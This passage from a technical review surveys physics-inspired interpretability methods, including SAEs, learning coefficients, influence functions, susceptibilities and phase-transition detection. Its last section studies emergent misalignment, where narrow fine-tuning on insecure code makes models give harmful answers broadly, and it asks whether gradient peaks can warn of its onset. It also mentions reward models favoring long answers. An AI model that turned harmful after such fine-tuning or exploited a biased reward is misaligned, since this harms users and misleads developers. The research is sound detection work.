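This discourages absorption. In the earlier example, a general feature u is present in 25% of inputs and a specific feature v in 5%, always together with u. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one entry, along u. If the entry is active whenever u is present, it misses only v, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it is inactive whenever v is present, it misses all of u + v in those inputs, and the error is 0.10. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the error but saves only 0.03 in the sparsity penalty, so it raises the total loss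 if the two terms have equal weight. Bussmann and colleagues tested this method on Gemma-2-2B and found less absorption and better separation of concepts than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction.

The nested entries may still not match the true features. In the example, the best single direction is roughly u + 0.24v, which lowers the error to 0.038. David Chanin and colleagues called this effect feature hedging in 2025 and found that it also affects the inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs. An interpreter who read the entry as a pure "starts with S" feature would be slightly wrong, though a physicist might accept the added v component, since renormalised couplings also change to account for what has been removed.

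Probabilistic SAEs can change resolution more continuously because they represent each feature's strength as a distribution rather than a single number. In the ideal case of independent Gaussian features, information theory assigns ½ log₂(S/D) bits to a feature with variance S, where D is the tolerated error per feature, if S is above D, and none otherwise. With variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and D = 0.5, the features get 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 bits. Raising D to 2 reduces these to 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the features with the lowest variance lose all their bits first.

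The approach has not yet worked well in practice. In 2025, Zachary Baker and Yuxiao Li tested a variational SAE, one kind of probabilistic SAE, on the small language model Pythia-70M. Compared with an ordinary SAE, its features were more independent, but it did worse on the main measures and left many more entries unused. Even the ideal scheme ranks features by variance, which may have little to do with their effect on the model's output.

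### Testing whether a dropped direction matters

To show that a dropped direction has no causal effect, researchers have to patch it with values from other inputs and check that the chosen output stays within the tolerated error. They need to vary the dropped directions together as well as one at a time, because directions can be redundant, like the first-layer heads of Pythia-1B. For example, if an output equals the larger of two signals and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to zero.

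By this standard, the network uses some of what SAEs drop. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same size did. Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim showed that the gap largely disappeared when the random errors were more like real activations. The reconstruction errors may therefore not be unusually harmful for their size, but they still affect the output.

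Interventions can also make an unused direction look important. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a direction can activate a pathway the model does not normally use. A convincing test should therefore keep the patched activations close to those the model produces without intervention.

The synthetic grammar with 163,840 inputs is small enough for a researcher to try every synonym swap on every input and record the largest change in a network's output. That change would be an exact worst-case bound on the effect of ignoring which synonym appears, for that network. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, so a researcher would have to prove the bound or rely on a search that might miss the worst case.

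## Do the methods work on large language models, and do they add to existing tools?

Researchers already study language models with ablation, probes and SAEs. A method from statistical physics adds something only if it finds structure those tools miss, predicts a change before it happens, or gives the same answer with less computing power. This test is close to the pragmatic standard of Neel Nanda and colleagues.

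Much of the evidence comes from the Pythia family of language models. Researchers at Timaeus developed several of the methods and ran most of the tests.

### Learning coefficients and compression

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer, so researchers need an indirect check on the estimates. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. A model in a wide valley should tolerate coarser rounding than one in a narrow valley.

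Their argument compares two volumes. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the allowed region has a volume of about ε^λ. The coarsest usable grid is then roughly the one with h^d = ε^λ, and the number of bits per weight, log₂(1/h), is

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

With ε = 1/256, a model with λ = d/2 needs 4 bits per weight, and one with λ = d/4 needs 2. The argument is only approximate, because a cell can have a small volume and still stick out of the region in some direction.

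Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed finer grids. Over selected ranges of training, straight lines fitted the results with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This suggests that the estimates contain information about models of this size, but it is not a close test of the formula, which applies when ε is very small. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, which is less than any grid needs. The LLC and the required precision also both rose during training, so a shared trend could explain part of the fit, as it explained much of the agreement that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. The LLC doesn't save any work here either, because rounding the weights and measuring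 the loss is easier than sampling. Urdshals and colleagues present compression partly as a check on the estimates, which they acknowledge are still sensitive to the sampler's settings.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

Training data attribution tries to identify the training examples that most affected a particular output. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on a query would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a model with a single weight, the estimate is

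−g_q g_i / μ,

where g_q and g_i are the slopes of the loss on the query and on example i, and μ is the curvature of the total training loss. With many weights, μ becomes a matrix that researchers must invert. They cannot do this if the loss is flat in some directions, because it would mean dividing by zero. Common approximations add a constant to the curvature, and one of the best, EK-FAC, also treats each layer separately.

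Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inversion. They sample a local cloud of weights around the trained network and calculate

−Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_q),

where ℓ_i and ℓ_q are the losses on the training example and the query. This is a susceptibility in which the outside field is the importance of one training example. If the total loss is quadratic and a pull of strength γ holds the weight in place, the weight has a variance of 1/(μ + γ) in the cloud. The covariance is then g_q g_i/(μ + γ), so the method gives the classical answer with γ added to the curvature.

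The best test of such a method is to retrain the network on different data. Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier of about 2 million parameters on many random subsets of its training images and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. Their method was about as accurate as EK-FAC, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both did better than two other methods.

The results on language models were less clear. On a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method predicted the effects of retraining less well than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to difficulties with sampling. For larger Pythia models, they compared only the time and memory each method needed to find the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries. On the largest models, their method was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of memory, but retraining these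 models to check the answers would have taken too much computation. The experiments therefore do not yet show that the method gives equally good answers about a large language model with less computation. Its speed advantage would also shrink with many queries, because much of EK-FAC's computation is preparation that researchers do only once.

The method's clearest advantage is that one set of draws gives the influence between every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same covariance to measure how similarly a network treats two examples, but its large-scale demonstration is on an image classifier.

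### Susceptibility clusters and SAE features

Baker and colleagues' experiment on a 3-million-parameter model recovered a circuit that researchers already knew. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for unknown structure in a larger model, Pythia-14M. They calculated every attention head's susceptibility to each of 780,000 tokens in context. This gave each token a list of numbers, one per head, and they searched for groups of tokens with similar lists.

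To find the groups, they built a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours. The conductance of a group is the share of its tokens' link ends that belong to links leaving the group. If the tokens have 1,000 link ends and 200 belong to links that leave the group, the conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance of about 1. The algorithm starts from one token, finds the surrounding group with the lowest conductance, removes that group and starts again.

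This produced 510 clusters. Gordon and colleagues examined 30 chosen at random, and in most of them more than 90% of the tokens fit a single theme. The clusters depend on a token's role as well as its identity. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, and the variable names h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they follow a multiplication sign.

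Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters through modes, which are patterns in the probabilities of the next token. Suppose some sentence endings usually lead to a capital letter and others to a new line. One mode is the average of these two continuations, and another is the contrast between them. A token's susceptibility is the sum of the model's responses to the modes, each weighted by how much that mode contributes to the token following its context. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. But nobody can calculate the modes of real text, because its true probabilities are unknown, so the link between any particular cluster and a mode is a hypothesis.

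They then compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, a model five times larger. They counted a feature as a match if it was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

The matches are evidence that the two methods find some of the same patterns. The other 251 clusters could be structures that SAEs miss, but they could also result from the difference between the two models or the strictness of the matching rule. Even two SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their features. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because an SAE describes a token with several features, while their method puts it in a single cluster. To show that an unmatched cluster corresponds to a real mechanism, researchers would need to change that mechanism and observe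 the effect on the cluster's tokens.

The clusters partly carried over to larger models. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the graph with susceptibilities from Pythia models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters still had a conductance well below 1. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models should respond to more patterns, so the method probably loses detail as models grow. Possible reasons include poorer sampling and less reliable distances between longer lists. The researchers suggest applying dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, to the susceptibilities.

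### Choosing data to change what a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities in reverse, to calculate which change in the data should produce a desired change in the model. They write the response as

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists the changes in the weight of each training token and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measured quantities. The matrix χ holds the susceptibilities, here with one column per token. The smallest change in the data with the desired effect is

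dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. With one quantity and two tokens of susceptibility 3 and 4, raising the quantity by 1 requires weight changes of 0.12 and 0.16.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They selected the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, using the component of the response matrix in which Baker and colleagues had found it. They then retrained the model, weighting these tokens zero, one, two or four times as much as usual in the loss, with four random seeds for each setting. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At double and quadruple weight, they formed earlier. Models trained with the usual weight typically had one induction head, while those with quadruple weight often had three.

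This is stronger evidence than the original correlation, because changing the data changed the circuit as predicted. It is less clear that susceptibilities were needed to choose the data. Many of the selected tokens were parts of rare terms appearing for the second time, where copying helps. A researcher who knew about induction could have selected repeated phrases directly, and the main experiment did not compare the two selection methods.

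In a second experiment, small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. Two rules fit all the training data. The Nested rule checks the order of the brackets, while the Equal-Count rule only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out sequences on which the rules give different answers, such as "())(". On these sequences, a model that uses the Nested rule scores close to 100%, and one that uses the Equal-Count rule scores close to zero.

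Both rules can reach zero loss, so under the free-energy formula the one with the lower LLC is more probable. With n training examples, and ignoring constants, raising a solution's LLC by 1 makes it n times less probable. Wang and Murfet therefore used susceptibilities to find sequences that should raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. "Almost nested" sequences have an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have one extra pair of either opening or closing brackets, and closing brackets are ahead for more of their length. Wang and Murfet added each kind to the data and trained 100 new models per dataset.

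| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Average accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested sequences | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, little change for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal sequences | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 49.7% |

Both changes altered behaviour as intended, although the two rules agree on every sequence in the new training data. A test of accuracy on similar sequences could not have distinguished the resulting models. However, the second change worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had planned. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of small changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities can identify influential examples than that they can predict exactly what those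 examples will do.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, apply the same method to a practical problem, bias in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may learn to favor long answers because length and quality often go together in its data. They train a reward model on pairs of answers with a known preference, measure its bias with averages over a local cloud of weights, and use susceptibilities to reweight the pairs before training again. They use the cloud because they regard bias as a property of how the model computes a score, which a single loss value may not reveal. The obvious alternative for length bias is to balance the pairs by length, so the susceptibility method would have to remove more of the bias or preserve more of the model's accuracy to justify the extra work.

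### Networks trained on physical data

Researchers often know which large-scale variables matter in data from a physical system, whereas with text they have to guess. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to test susceptibilities outside language. The team worked at universities and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, although Hitchcock had previously tested samplers with a Timaeus researcher.

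Their first system was percolation on a 16 × 16 grid. Each site is occupied with probability h, and the data include only grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6, and it learned to predict the sites one by one. Because h is a natural physical field, they could calculate the model's response to it directly.

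The overall susceptibility mostly reflected how well the model had adjusted to different densities of occupied sites. Hitchcock and colleagues then counted only the loss at critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. This restricted susceptibility was highest at low h, which they took to mean that sparse grids would be best for learning about paths. They retrained the model on data weighted towards low or high h, and the models that saw more of the sparse grids learned to generate connected paths faster.

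This prediction succeeded in a direct comparison with other measures. The loss and the size of its gradient predicted the result less cleanly. The next best predictor was how well the gradient at a given h lined up with the gradient at critical sites. But the researchers made the prediction only after using their knowledge of percolation to identify the critical sites, and nobody knows the equivalent for most language tasks.

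In the second system, a transformer predicted the motion of particles that collide in a box. The data had no natural field, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by giving more weight to states with strong collision forces. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads was positive, which suggested that they handled collisions badly. It became negative just as the model's error on colliding particles fell rapidly, while the susceptibility of the whole model stayed flat. This links the model's new ability to handle collisions to the attention heads, but the error already showed when that ability appeared. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically check how much their results depend on the sampler's settings.

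### Detecting transitions in a model's outputs

All these methods need access to a model's weights. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for sudden changes in what the model writes. It adapts a method that physicists use to find phase transitions without choosing an order parameter in advance.

They vary one control parameter, such as a number in the prompt, and compare the distributions of the model's outputs on either side of each value. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

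½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p and q are the probabilities of output x on the two sides. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. If a model answers "True" 10% of the time on one side and 90% on the other, the distance is 0.8.

Arnold and colleagues mainly use a related measure that is easier to estimate. It is based on an ideal judge who sees one output and gives the probability that it came from each side. The measure is the average of 2P − 1, where P is the probability the judge gives to the correct side. In the example, P is 0.9 for 90% of outputs and 0.1 for the rest, so the measure is 0.64. A peak in the measure marks a possible transition. For very small steps, the measure is proportional to the Fisher information for the control parameter.

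They tested the method by asking models whether a number was larger than 42. Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B showed a clear peak at 42, but the base models showed none. When the prompt was only a number, the Pythia models' output changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokeniser encodes most numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. The method found a change that nobody had specified beforehand, though the cause was not a learned concept.

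Arnold and colleagues call any rapid change a phase transition, so a peak need not sharpen as the system grows to count as one. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Pythia-70M went from nearly fixed outputs to sensible ones at a temperature of about 0.02, and from sensible outputs to random ones at about 0.5. A transition like the second one also appeared in a model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores context. The second transition therefore need not involve interaction between tokens, and Arnold and colleagues suggest calling it a crossover.

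*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all switch from meaningful text to nonsense at the same temperature. This agreement across model sizes does not settle whether the change is a true phase transition. Tokens correspond to spins in the comparison with a magnet, so researchers would have to test whether the change sharpens as the text gets longer.

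Peaks can also falsely suggest a transition when training checkpoints are compared. For short prompts, the outputs of a Pythia model changed sharply near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, but each peak came from a single unusual checkpoint, after which the outputs returned almost to what they had been. Comparing averages over several checkpoints before and after each candidate transition made these false transitions less prominent.

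### The onset of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) studied when it begins and what else changes at the same time.

Arnold and Lörch combined the distance between output distributions with order parameters written in plain English. Another language model judged each answer on properties such as its alignment or its wordiness. The researchers could then calculate how much of the total change in the outputs each property captured. For example, if the distance between the full outputs before and after is 0.5, and the distance between the judge's ratings for alignment is 0.3, alignment captures 60% of the change. The percentages for different properties need not add up to 100, because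 the properties can overlap. These percentages provide more information than a misalignment score alone, but they depend on the judge and on which properties the researchers think to include.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports Arnold and Lörch's finding that behaviour changed well after the gradient peaked. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning, although developers can measure it without any theory from physics. The physics-style analysis mainly helps show what changed and when the change appeared in the model's answers. The paper also cites separate work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who found that several families of models learn a direction for misalignment within a narrow range of training steps, which supports the claim that the onset of misalignment is sudden. To use the gradient as an alarm, a developer would also need to know how often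 it peaks during harmless fine-tuning.
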